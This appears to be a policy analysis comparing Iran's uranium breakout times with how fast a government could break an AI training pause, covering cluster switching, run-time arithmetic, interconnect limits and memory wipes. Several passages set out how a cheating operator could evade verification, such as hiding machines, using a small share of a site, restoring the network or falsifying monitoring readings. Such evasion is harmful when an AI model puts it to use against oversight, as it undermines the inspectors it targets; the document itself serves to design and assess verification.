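Going to zero enrichment and zero stock would have added almost a year to the breakout time with the machines and installation speed assumed for 2015, but adds about five weeks with those of 2025. Sharp's rougher figures give two months. Iran could now install more capacity in 25 days than the 2015 deal allowed it to run. The 300 kg of gas permitted under the deal saves about 950 SWU of enrichment work, which a plant built from zero would do in under two weeks by its fifth month.

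This is only true of a small stock. If Iran kept enough 3.67% uranium for a bomb, it would need about two months even if it had to install every centrifuge first, and with 42 kg of 60% uranium it would need three weeks. A deal must therefore cover the whole stock, including the less enriched uranium that gets less attention than the 60% part. The IAEA has also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of this less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. But once nearly all of the stock is gone, removing the rest gains little.

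Machine output is less certain than the table suggests. Sharp's 6 SWU is for the IR-6, the best centrifuge Iran had in large numbers, and he calculated it from the amount of 60% uranium that two cascades produced. Iran Watch gets 6.6 from a different pair of cascades at Fordow. If the true figure is the 3.6 that Albright and colleagues used, breakout under zero-zero takes 6.5 months instead of 5.0. Fewer than a quarter of the advanced machines that Iran had installed by May 2025 were IR-6s, and Iran Watch estimates only 4 SWU for the others. With that mix, breakout takes 5.7 months, and all of these times are well under a year.

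Slower installation would lengthen breakout, but breakout time grows only with the square root of the slowdown, so halving the installation rate adds just 41%. Zero-zero would give a full year only if Iran could install no more than about one cascade of 6-SWU machines a month.

### Whether Iran has the machines

Five months at Sharp's rate requires about 5,100 advanced centrifuges, which is the assumption most open to doubt. Sharp says that Iran may have kept up its 2025 pace partly by installing stored machines, and that a shortage of raw materials could slow it.

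Iran Watch's counts suggest he is right to worry. Between February 2021 and May 2025, Iran added about 13,300 advanced centrifuges to its declared plants. That is about 260 a month, or one and a half cascades, which is a quarter of the rate in the model. The factories may or may not have been working much faster by 2025. If Iran could install only 260 a month, in the same mix of centrifuge models, zero-zero would give a breakout time of about eleven months, nearly as long as under the 2015 deal.

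The average covers only machines that Iran put where inspectors could see them. If Iran also kept back the 10% that Iran Watch considers, about 1,330 machines, it could install those first and finish in about seven and a half months. When asked in 2023 whether Iran had diverted any centrifuges, Rafael Grossi of the IAEA answered, "We don't know," according to Lawfare. The article adds that the agency's records also have gaps on the production of rotors and bellows (the spinning tubes and their flexible joints).

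Iran might also salvage some centrifuges. Iran Watch counts 3,930 advanced machines that Iran had installed but was not running when the June 2025 strikes began. A centrifuge at rest is less likely to break when the ground shakes or the power fails. Together with the hypothetical reserve, these machines would cover the full five months without any new production. But analysts widely assume that the cascades now under rubble are damaged or destroyed, according to JINSA's *MOUs Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal* (2026). The machines are also at known sites, so a deal that eliminated centrifuges would presumably remove them before Iran could use them.

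JINSA wrote in June 2026 that Iran was not known to be making centrifuges or parts, but this means little because inspectors have been unable to monitor the workshops since 2021. Stricker and Dubowitz say in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the strikes of 2025 and 2026 destroyed most of Iran's nuclear assets. However, Nephew (2026) noticed in *The Abiding Question of the Iranian Bomb*, a week into the war, that the published list of US targets did not include the nuclear programme, so the 2026 strikes may have added less to the damage than Stricker and Dubowitz imply.

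Sharp leaves out another possible bottleneck. Starting from zero, Iran would have to feed in more than nine tonnes of natural uranium as gas. The strikes heavily damaged its declared plant for making the gas, at Isfahan. Unless Iran already has enough gas, it would need to repair that plant or use a secret one.

Six to seven months therefore looks too short for a deal signed now, and closer to a year seems plausible during the deal's first year or two. But the proposed moratorium would last for years, giving Iran time to rebuild factories and collect materials. Sharp's figure is a better guide to the later years, especially if the deal doesn't cover the factories.

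### What a secret plant could do

All of this assumes Iran installs its machines where others can see them. Iran Watch estimated how long secret plants of several sizes would take to make enough uranium for five weapons, at 20 kg each. The largest would be about the size Iran had planned for Fordow before other governments exposed it in 2009, and would fit in twice the area of an ice hockey rink.

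| Secret plant | From 60% uranium | From 5% uranium | From natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,132 centrifuges | 15 days | 5 months | 16 months |
| 1,566 centrifuges | 29 days | 10 months | 33 months |
| 1,044 centrifuges | 45 days | 16 months | 50 months |
| Two plants of 1,044 | 23 days | 8 months | 25 months |

These times can't be compared directly with Sharp's because they are for five weapons and exclude building the plant and installing the centrifuges. For one significant quantity from natural uranium, the largest plant would need about four and a half months. Installing its centrifuges at Sharp's rate, and starting each one as it was installed, would add a month and a half. The total of six months is about the same as for zero-zero at a declared site. Iran would also have had to dig and wire the halls first.

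Iran may have dug part of an underground site. The Washington Examiner (2026) describes a possible one under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, that may be deeper than Fordow and beyond the reach of the largest American bombs.

The starting stock matters far more for a secret plant than for a declared one, because a secret plant has to stay small and can't make up for poor feed by adding machines every month. Removing the 60% uranium lengthens its work about tenfold, and removing the 5% uranium as well lengthens it more than thirtyfold. This is the best argument for the "zero stock" half of the proposal. Iran Watch assumes that each extra day also brings some risk of an informant or a mistake, and the strikes of June 2025 showed how well Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme. By November 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work,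 according to The Business Times, which suggests it did not think it knew enough.

### Counting the machines

Sharp's remedy is a deal that covers centrifuges as well as enrichment and stocks. Iran would destroy any centrifuges it has in storage, and inspectors would return to the workshops that make them. Neither measure had appeared in the leaked terms when he wrote.

People who disagree with him about much else want similar restrictions. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a permanent ban on Iranian enrichment, wants Iran to dismantle, export or destroy its centrifuges, their components and the factories that make them (FDD 2026). It would reluctantly accept a 20-year ban with the same conditions, arguing that Iran's expertise would fade in that time. The Washington Institute would extend these demands to the networks that buy materials, and would forbid enrichment research even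 at universities or by computer simulation.

Destroying centrifuges is safer than disabling and storing them. According to FPRI, the Institute for Science and International Security could not find even a hypothetical way of disabling centrifuges in 2015 that would take Iran more than six months to reverse.

*Negotiating on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) predicted that Sharp and Swanson's article would have little influence because Trump had said he wanted a one-page agreement.

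Iran would have to declare how many centrifuges it has, and that number would be harder to verify because inspectors have no production records after early 2021. They could watch Iran destroy 1,000 machines without knowing whether another 1,330 were in a tunnel. Inspecting the centrifuge factories is easier, because it only requires a reliable record from now on, and it would also limit the damage from a false declaration. Starting from natural uranium, 1,330 hidden machines would need about 13 months to make a bomb's worth if the factories were shut, but Iran would need only seven and a half months if the factories were also producing machines at their old average rate.

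## A declared commercial AI cluster turned to a frontier training run

Under a zero-zero deal Iran would have to spend months installing centrifuges before it could make a bomb's worth of uranium. A government that agreed to stop training stronger AI models would still have its machines, because it would need the same chips to serve customers. If it then broke the agreement, the sum would be

breakout time = switching time + run time + time for later training and testing

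Outsiders can calculate the run time from public figures. At the largest sites, the run is now so short that switching the cluster over and later training probably take up most of the total time. Outsiders know much less about how long those two steps take.

### Switching from customers to training

The operators first take some machines away from customers. They set the scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, to stop sending customer requests to those machines and start a training job on them. They also have to load training software, copy in the data, and make sure the network can carry the constant exchange of corrections between chips.

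Copying the data is quick. If there are 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), stored at four bytes each, they take up 200 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line would deliver in under five hours.

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used all its servers to answer users at busy times of day and moved some of them to research and training each night, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek's own account, reposted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, says that over 24 hours at the end of February its two main models occupied 278 servers at the peak and about 227 on average. Each server had eight Nvidia H800 chips, which makes 2,224 chips at the peak. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had trained one of those models, V3, on 2,048 H800s, so the servers answering users at the peak had enough chips to train it.

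The gap between peak and average is about 410 chips, and switching a few hundred chips overnight is much easier than switching a million. "Research and training" may also mean many small experiments, which a broken machine disrupts less than it would one enormous run. DeepSeek's routine shows that the switch can be done in hours, but only at a small scale.

Software is less of an obstacle than it might seem. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) reports that on the day DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, the open-source programs SGLang and Miles could together serve it and train it further by reinforcement learning. Training a model from scratch takes other software, which a company that has built a frontier model already has.

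The most useful evidence for a large site is Colossus, the Memphis data centre where xAI trained its Grok models. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, says training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. This is a sales claim, and the company doesn't say how many of the 100,000 chips were working by then. But those 19 days included bringing in and connecting racks, which a working data centre has already done. Nineteen days therefore looks like a high estimate for prepared operators at a site whose network suits training. A few days seems more likely, and a day might be possible.

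The main condition is that the network between the chips is fast enough for training. NVIDIA claims that its equipment kept data moving at 95% of capacity at Colossus, and that standard Ethernet would have managed 60%. A site built only to run models for customers may have much slower links between its chips, in which case its operators would have to rewire it or accept a slower training run.

Preparing for the training run could take longer than switching the cluster over to it. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, point out that developers normally run smaller experiments before a much larger run, and that these take time however many chips are available. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A government planning a breakout would do that work beforehand, and could do so legally if the agreement allowed small runs.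 Iran did much the same with its modified cascade at Fordow.

### How long the run takes

The formula for the run is simpler than anything in uranium enrichment:

run time = FLOP / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run actually gets. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Berg and Ho assume 40%. For a run the size of Grok 4's on 100,000 H100-equivalents, this gives

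5×10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days

The table applies the formula to three sizes of run. The chip counts for named sites are Epoch AI's estimates at the end of November 2026, except the count for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The run times are calculated from those counts, and Epoch AI has not endorsed them.

| Chips used | H100-equivalents | GPT-4's size (2.1×10^25 FLOP) | Grok 4's size (5×10^26) | Ten times Grok 4 (5×10^27) |
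|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 8 days | 179 days | 4.9 years |
| Round figure | 100,000 | 6 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 18 hours | 18 days | 177 days |
| Round figure | 1 million | 15 hours | 14 days | 145 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 10 hours | 10 days | 98 days |
| Five largest US sites together | 4,851,000 | 3 hours | 3 days | 30 days |
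| US national project, end of 2027 | 27 million | Half an hour | 13 hours | 5 days |

The last column assumes a larger run than Grok 4, which dates from July 2025 and is only the largest run outsiders know about. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run by the end of 2026 would be close to 5×10^27 FLOP.

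Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is the largest site that Epoch AI tracks. It could finish a run of Grok 4's size in about ten days. To lengthen that to a year, the breakout time the Iran negotiators wanted, an agreement would have to limit a site to about 40,000 H100-equivalents, which is under 3% of Colossus 2's capacity and about half of Horinger's.

An independent calculation gives a similar answer. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size a month. At that rate, it would finish a run of Grok 4's size in about 31 days. The formula gives 39 days for the 370,000 H100-equivalents the site had at the time, or about 31 days if utilisation is 50% instead of 40%.

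Several inputs could be wrong by about as much as the estimates of Iran's centrifuge output were. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. If the chip count were off by up to that factor, Colossus 2 would need between 7 and 14 days instead of ten. If utilisation were as low as 30%, it would need 13 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the ten days to five, since an H100 works twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. DeepSeek trains partly in 8-bit arithmetic, and Berg and Ho assume it for their national project.

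An operator also doesn't have to use the whole site. A quarter of Colossus 2 could finish the same run in 39 days, and a tenth could finish it in 98, while the rest of the chips continued to serve customers. Iran in 2013 gained a lot from using every centrifuge, but the operator of a very large data centre can do the run without using most of its chips, which might make the run less obvious.

### Pooling many sites

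A government could go further and take over several companies' data centres. The five largest sites in the United States have a combined 4.85 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center*, all the working sites in its database had only 5.2 million as recently as March 2026, about a quarter of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. A government that pooled only its leading developers' machines would therefore miss a lot of capacity, some of it in ordinary cloud services.

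Berg and Ho consider a much larger effort, in which the US government consolidates private AI computing and spends as large a share of the economy on it as the Apollo programme took at its peak. They estimate that this would allow a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP on about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimate the size of the run in two ways, getting 1.2×10^29 from the budget and 3×10^29 from chip sales. The formula above, with 8-bit arithmetic and 100 days, gives 1.9×10^29. Most of the growth comes from buying chips. They estimate that pooling existing chips would give the largest project only four to five times as much computing, but a government breaking an agreement could do that first.

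The times in the lower rows of the table are too short, though. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the steps have to run in order. Extra chips can make each step faster, but only up to a point. Epoch AI has projected that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, so a run on a million or more is plausible, but a thirteen-hour run on 27 million is not. Sites far apart would also have to exchange corrections over long-distance links, and the government would first have to take control of other companies' machines, which would add to the switching time.

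### After the main run

Pre-training, the long first stage, produces a model that predicts text well. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, and test it. Breakout time for Iran left out the work of building a weapon, but it makes sense to include these later stages in the estimate for an AI cluster because much of that work uses the same chips. The evidence on how long they take is poor.

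*GPT 6*, an independent tracker's page on OpenAI's latest series, gives a rough guess that pre-training of GPT-6 Astra ended around July 2026. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, which suggests that everything after pre-training took one to two months, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. When Epoch AI compares companies' spending on computing with their models, it matches each period's spending to models released a quarter later. Both gaps include work that a government could skip, such as preparing a product for sale.

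The next table adds up the three parts for a run of Grok 4's size on Colossus 2. The fast case assumes 8-bit arithmetic and the slow case assumes 20% utilisation. The 14 and 30 days for later work are unmeasured assumptions about a government in a hurry.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1 day | 3 days | 19 days |
| Run | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| Later training and testing | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days |
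| Total | 20 days | 43 days | 99 days |

The total breakout time is between three weeks and a little over three months, and the training run takes a quarter of that or less. Doubling the number of chips would cut the middle estimate only from 43 days to 38. With 100,000 chips, the middle estimate would be 178 days, including 145 for the run, and doubling the chips would save more than two months. A limit on chips therefore has to be quite strict to lengthen breakout time much.

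### Existing models as stock

All of these figures are for training from scratch, which is like calculating Iran's breakout time from natural uranium. A developer under a pause would still have its finished models and would be running them for customers on the same machines.

Analysts can calculate exactly how much work a kilogram of 3.5% uranium saves, but nobody has a similar formula for AI models. In the simplest case, the forbidden model needs 10^27 FLOP and the developer already has a model of the same design trained with half that amount. Colossus 2 could then finish the training in 10 days instead of 20. If the developer wants a much larger model, the old weights won't fit the new design and the developer mostly has to start again, although the old model can still help by writing practice problems or checking answers.

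Reinforcement learning makes the stock more valuable. The developer has an existing model attempt a problem many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, the work the site was built for. If reinforcement learning could produce the forbidden abilities with a tenth of Grok 4's FLOP, Colossus 2 would need one day and Horinger 18 days instead of 179. The tenth is only an illustration. The real share depends on the model and the problems, and developers often find it out by trying.

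A limit on pre-training alone would miss this. Scher and Thiergart write about limits on pre-training but accept that international agreements may later have to focus on inference or on training after the main run.

FLOP may also be the wrong unit for this route, because how fast chips produce answers depends heavily on their memory and the links between them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks by itself, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. If reinforcement learning depends mainly on inference, breakout time by this route could be falling considerably faster than FLOP counts suggest.

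The comparison with uranium fails in one important way, because a model doesn't get used up and can be copied in minutes. The 2015 deal could limit Iran's stock, and inspectors could weigh what was left. No agreement can remove a model while letting the developer serve customers with it.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, which inspectors would monitor closely. That would help against a secret site, whose operator would have to train a model first. At the declared site, however, a cheating operator would already have the weights.

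### Better algorithms

The work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium is fixed for given enrichment levels of the feed and tails, but AI researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation.

Grok 4 shows how loosely FLOP and ability are connected. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some suspect it lacked better methods that other companies had found. Those companies were spending much of their computing on experiments to find good training recipes. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said such experiments were essential before committing to a long, expensive run.

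This is a problem for a pause that bans only large runs, because the experiments could continue legally. If the experiments halved the FLOP needed for a given ability every year, a cluster the size of Horinger would need 179 days today, 89 days after one year and 45 after two, even if it never received another chip.

At the largest sites, new chips have mattered more. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest site would have needed 145 days for a run of Grok 4's size. By June 2025 this had fallen to 48 days, by May 2026 to 19, and by November 2026 to 10. If sites keep growing at that rate and better algorithms also halve the computation needed each year, the run will take about a day and a half by late 2027.

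Better algorithms would cut the total breakout time at the largest site only from about 43 days to 35, because switching and later training would still take as long. They make much more difference to small clusters. Horinger, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* cites as an example of how far China is behind, has only about 5% of Colossus 2's capacity. With two years of better algorithms, it could still do a forbidden run in six or seven weeks, and inspectors would then have to watch many more sites of that size.

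### AI's missing significant quantity

So far, the compute used to train Grok 4 has been the threshold for a frontier run, as 25 kg of uranium-235 is for a bomb. It's convenient because outsiders have a figure for it, but nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 5×10^26 FLOP. An agreement could define the threshold as a fixed number of FLOP, a share of the compute used in the largest run, or a particular ability that models must not have.

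Inspectors would find a fixed threshold easiest to work with, because they can convert it to chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million H100-hours, and a site with fewer unexplained hours than that can't have done the run from scratch. But a fixed threshold quickly stops distinguishing frontier models from others. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A pause would stop that count from rising, but better algorithms would still make models below the threshold more capable.

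An agreement could instead forbid any run larger than, say, a tenth of the largest so far. That limit would rise as the largest run grew, but under a pause the largest run stops growing, so the limit would be fixed anyway.

The parties would also have to know how large the biggest run was, and developers often don't disclose that. Epoch AI has had to estimate the size of some models from their benchmark scores because their developers published too little. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, even though Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now top Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A tenth of the largest run would be 5×10^26 FLOP if the trend has carried the frontier to 5×10^27, but only 5×10^25 if Grok 4's run is still the largest. Colossus 2 would need ten days for the larger amount and one day for the smaller.

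Breakout time is falling under one of these definitions and rising under the other. The largest site's capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which cuts the time needed to reach a fixed threshold by about 70% a year. But if the run itself grows fivefold a year, theime needed to complete it rises by about half each year. Developers have kept up partly by training for longer, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018.

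A threshold based on a tested ability, such as breaking into protected computer networks without help, would be closest to what governments fear. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a violation would show up only after the training had worked. Nobody can reliably predict how many FLOP a given ability will take either, so nobody can calculate a breakout time from it.

The tests are also weak. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, and that inspectors would have to make sure they were testing the right model. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Inspectors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether an agreement used the index or those tasks.

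This makes a fairly strong case that AI has no stable equivalent of the significant quantity. A model's danger depends on methods that improve every year, on what its users connect it to, and on how much computing power they let it use to answer. Any threshold negotiators choose will be partly arbitrary and will soon be out of date.

The IAEA's 25 kg is also a planning convention. Such a figure has to be low enough to leave a margin, and everyone has to use the same one, but it doesn't have to mark the exact point where danger begins. An AI agreement could choose a cautious FLOP threshold, count later training towards it, and lower it on a fixed schedule as algorithms improve.

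The reply seems right but incomplete. A shared threshold would help negotiators compare a limit of 40,000 chips with one of 400,000, just as breakout time helped them compare limits in the Iran talks. But the threshold would need far more updating than the IAEA's figure, and governments would have to agree on each change or on a formula for making changes.

Lowering the threshold would also make inspection harder. If the parties cut it tenfold after a few years, Colossus 2's run time would drop from ten days to one and Horinger's from 179 days to 18, even if neither site added a chip. Inspectors would have to visit more often, as they would if the IAEA lowered its plutonium figure. They would also have to cover clusters that were previously too small to matter, when Epoch AI, which tracks these sites full-time, had located only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing.

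## Data centres limited to running models: how much slower training becomes

An agreement could also let a data centre keep all its chips but slow the network that joins them, called the interconnect, so that it can carry customers' text but not most training corrections. This proposal is known as an interconnect limit. The Iran deal took machines out of use, whereas an interconnect limit would let operators keep them but make them poorly suited to training.

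The idea began as a suggestion that manufacturers sell chips in small fixed sets that owners can't easily connect to other sets. Scher and Thiergart adapted it to existing data centres. Inspectors would need to see a company's cables and switches but not its code, data or weights, which should make the limit easier for rival governments to accept. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists ways to separate permitted inference from prohibited training, including restrictions on bandwidth and delay between chips and a cap on how fast the chips may calculate.

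### Why training needs so much more traffic

To train a large model quickly, developers run many copies of it on different data. After each step, every copy sends its corrections to the others and receives the average. Each weight has its own correction, so the message is about as big as the model. A copy that serves customers doesn't need to exchange data with the other copies.

Scher and Thiergart compared the data rates needed to train and to run Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained mostly on groups of 128 H100s. During training, each group had to send about 812 GB of corrections every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB a second. The same group would need about 85 KB a second to answer users, roughly 1.5 million times less.

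Suppose a cap lets each rack send 10 MB a second, and the model has a trillion weights with one byte of correction for each. One update then takes

10^12 bytes / 10^7 bytes a second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

Without the cap, the same update would take 20 seconds over a single 400-gigabit link, a type commonly used between racks, according to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*. If the chips need ten seconds to compute each step and then wait 28 hours for the exchange, training becomes about 10,000 times slower. Colossus 2's ten-day run would take more than 260 years.

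| Cap on each group of chips | Time to send the update |
|---|---|
| No cap, one 400-gigabit link | 20 seconds |
| 10 MB a second | 28 hours |
| 1 MB a second | 12 days |
| 125 KB a second | 93 days |

The lowest cap, 125 KB a second, is the one Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 for a group of 128 chips, and it is already too low. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a 72-chip rack serving users could need about 1.4 MB a second. They assume that each chip handles up to 10,000 tokens a second, while the older calculation assumed about 300. An agreement would have to raise the cap as chips served users faster, and each increase would also let training updates through faster.

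The cap also slows operators down when they load a model into the chips' memory. At 125 KB a second, Llama would take about 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that opens the fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that operators could copy the weights to a server the inspectors trust, which would check them before passing them on.

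### The experiments of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers joined by a 100-gigabit link. Each server had two Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100. They trained a small version of Llama with 8 billion weights and another model with 3.7 billion, then had other models produce text, images and five-second videos for simulated users. Scher supervised the project, so it isn't an independent check of his proposal.

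| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB a second |
| Training with a low-communication method | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB a second |
| Generating images | Up to 700 KB a second |
| Generating text | About 10 KB a second |

Ordinary training therefore needed at least 200,000 times as much traffic as generating text. The two researchers proposed a limit of 1 MB a second, and all three kinds of customer work stayed below it. Image generation came close even though the system was handling only one request every two seconds, so a busy image service might need a higher limit. Video needed less traffic than images because the chips spent longer computing each clip.

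The low-communication method, a published way of training with much less traffic between groups of chips, cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitoring software still easily distinguished it from customer work, because its bursts of traffic were more than a hundred times the limit.

The experiments measured traffic but not how much a cap slows training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow it by something like a hundredfold, but their own figures suggest that the slowdown depends on the training method. Sending 10 TB takes about 83 minutes at 2 GB a second and would take 116 days at 1 MB a second, about 2,000 times as long. At the slower rate, the 100 GB of the low-communication run would take 28 hours, which is about 20 times the original 83 minutes and well short of a hundredfold slowdown. This is rough arithmetic for a very small model, and it assumes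 that both methods need about the same computing time.

Four chips are also too few to represent a commercial site. Operators often spread one large model over dozens of chips in several servers, and those chips exchange a lot of data even when only running the model. The cap would therefore have to limit data entering and leaving the whole group. The group could still train models, but 128 H100s would need about 300 years for a run of Grok 4's size. A small amount of extra training for an existing model would be much more feasible.

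The test software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify its readings. They estimate that one engineer could install such software for a company in a few weeks, which makes it suitable as a voluntary domestic measure. Rival governments would want hardware they could inspect. Amodo Design, which builds prototypes of verification equipment, has used programmable network cards to make a limiter that caps the traffic of each tray of chips. It has also tested equipment that records the traffic on a 400-gigabit link so that it can be checked later.

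### From slowdown to breakout time

The next table gives the breakout time for each slowdown, for a run of Grok 4's size on Colossus 2. Like the earlier middle estimate, each time includes three days for switching and 30 for later training and testing. The times assume the cap doesn't slow either stage.

| Slowdown of the run | Run time | Total breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 43 days |
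| 10 times | 98 days | 131 days |
| 34 times | 11 months | 1 year |
| 100 times | 2.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 350 times | 9.4 years | 9.5 years |

A slowdown of about 34 times would lengthen breakout time to the year that the Iran negotiators wanted, without removing any chips. Even a tenfold slowdown would triple the breakout time at Colossus 2, and the training run alone would take almost five years at Huawei's much smaller site at Horinger.

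The main doubt is whether the slowdown will be that large, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. One rough public estimate puts the slowdown at about tenfold for a trillion-weight model with a cap of 10 MB a second per rack. Its author, who claims no expertise in the field, extrapolated from a published run with 72 billion weights. That run used about 20 groups of chips, while a frontier site would need thousands, and nobody has published a test of these methods at that scale. If they work badly there, the slowdown would be greater than estimated.

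Scher and Thiergart allowed for such progress when they set their cap. They assumed that better methods could reduce training traffic 10,000-fold, from 131 GB a second to about 13 MB, and chose a cap low enough to slow training about a hundredfold even then. But that cap would now be too low for a busy rack. At 10 MB a second, the same assumption gives a slowdown of only 1.3 times, which would add about three days to Colossus 2's ten-day run. They call the assumption rough, and it was meant to be pessimistic, but it shows how much of the slowdown better training methods could remove, even if the network stayed the same.

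Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* is far more optimistic. It proposes capped groups of chips, with equipment that sends each customer request to a random group, and claims this would slow training by a factor of at least 350, and more probably 1,000 to 10,000. The figures come from an analysis that Anthropic's model Claude produced for the company, and nobody has yet built the design or had an opposing team attack it.

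The two estimates also concern different models. Lucid Computing assumes a forbidden model with about 60 trillion weights, ten times the size it estimates for current frontier models. A model that large wouldn't fit into one group's memory, so the groups would have to exchange data constantly even to run it. A trillion-weight model needs much less exchange between groups. Both estimates could therefore be roughly right, and an interconnect limit would protect best against models much larger than those already in service. It would do less to stop a developer from training a better model of the same size, an option that becomes more attractive as algorithms improve.

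Reinforcement learning weakens the limit further, since most of its computing is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a cap may not be effective against it and leave the question to later work. Lucid Computing's figures don't cover reinforcement learning within a single group either. If a developer could reach the forbidden abilities by training an existing model further, the slowdowns in the table might not apply, and nobody has measured which of them still would.

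### Wiping the memory

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers three quick measures: unplugging the cables between racks, limiting bandwidth with simple devices, and regularly erasing the machines. The author doubts that the first two would be enough with today's training methods. Wiping the memory every few minutes is one addition that would change the author's mind.

A group of chips that is slowly training a model has to store the unfinished weights. Wiping the storage would delete them, and the operators could then reload only approved files. However, proving to an inspector that nothing survived is difficult.

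Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to do this. The inspectors send a starting number, from which the machine computes enough numbers to fill its memory. They then ask for the numbers at random places in memory and allow about a millisecond for each answer. This is long enough to look up a stored number but too short to recompute it, so the machine can answer reliably only if the numbers fill its memory.

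Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and erased over 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of working memory. It then measured the erasure speed on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaling up that measurement gives an estimate of about 43 minutes to erase a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, not counting disks.

Disks make the process much slower. The test drive was rated at 4,000 MB a second but slowed after about 12 GB, and filling its 1 TB took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk space would need about 24 hours. This figure is a projection from one drive, though people sometimes repeat it as a test result. Amodo Design thinks writing to several drives in parallel might shorten the time, and also wants to look at keeping the disks outside the trays.

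Estimates of how much data would survive a wipe differ enormously. Amodo Design expects to get the unwipeable part below 1 GB. By another reading of the firm's figures, over 100 TB would remain in a full rack, mostly in spare drive capacity that the computer can't normally reach. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight takes up 1 TB, so 1 GB would hold a thousandth of it and 100 TB would hold a hundred copies. Taking the disks out of the racks would avoid most of this disagreement.

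A 43-minute wipe once a day would use about 3% of an operator's computing time, which an agreement could probably require. A 24-hour wipe once a week would use 14%. Wiping every few minutes isn't possible on current figures, because each wipe would take longer than the gap between wipes. Less frequent wipes would still limit how much training a group could build up before losing it, but nobody has published a measurement of how much this would add to the slowdown.

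### Putting the network back

Operators might not put up with a slow run at all. They could restore the fast network and train at full speed, so the time to a finished run is the shorter of

slowed run time, or refitting time + full-speed run time

Scher and Thiergart count the fact that the limit is easy to reverse as both an advantage and a weakness. If researchers found a way to train large models safely, governments could lift the limit by changing some equipment. But a new government could also drop the agreement quickly, as the United States did with the Iran deal.

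The refitting time depends on how the agreement requires the fast network to be disabled. If the network stays in place behind a physical switch, restoring it might take minutes, and breakout time at Colossus 2 would return to about 43 days. If technicians have unplugged the cables but left them in the building, they would have to reconnect every rack. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks, so a workforce that could reconnect and test 100 a day would finish in two weeks. That rate is an assumption, but the result is close to NVIDIA's figure of 19 days for the original Colossus.

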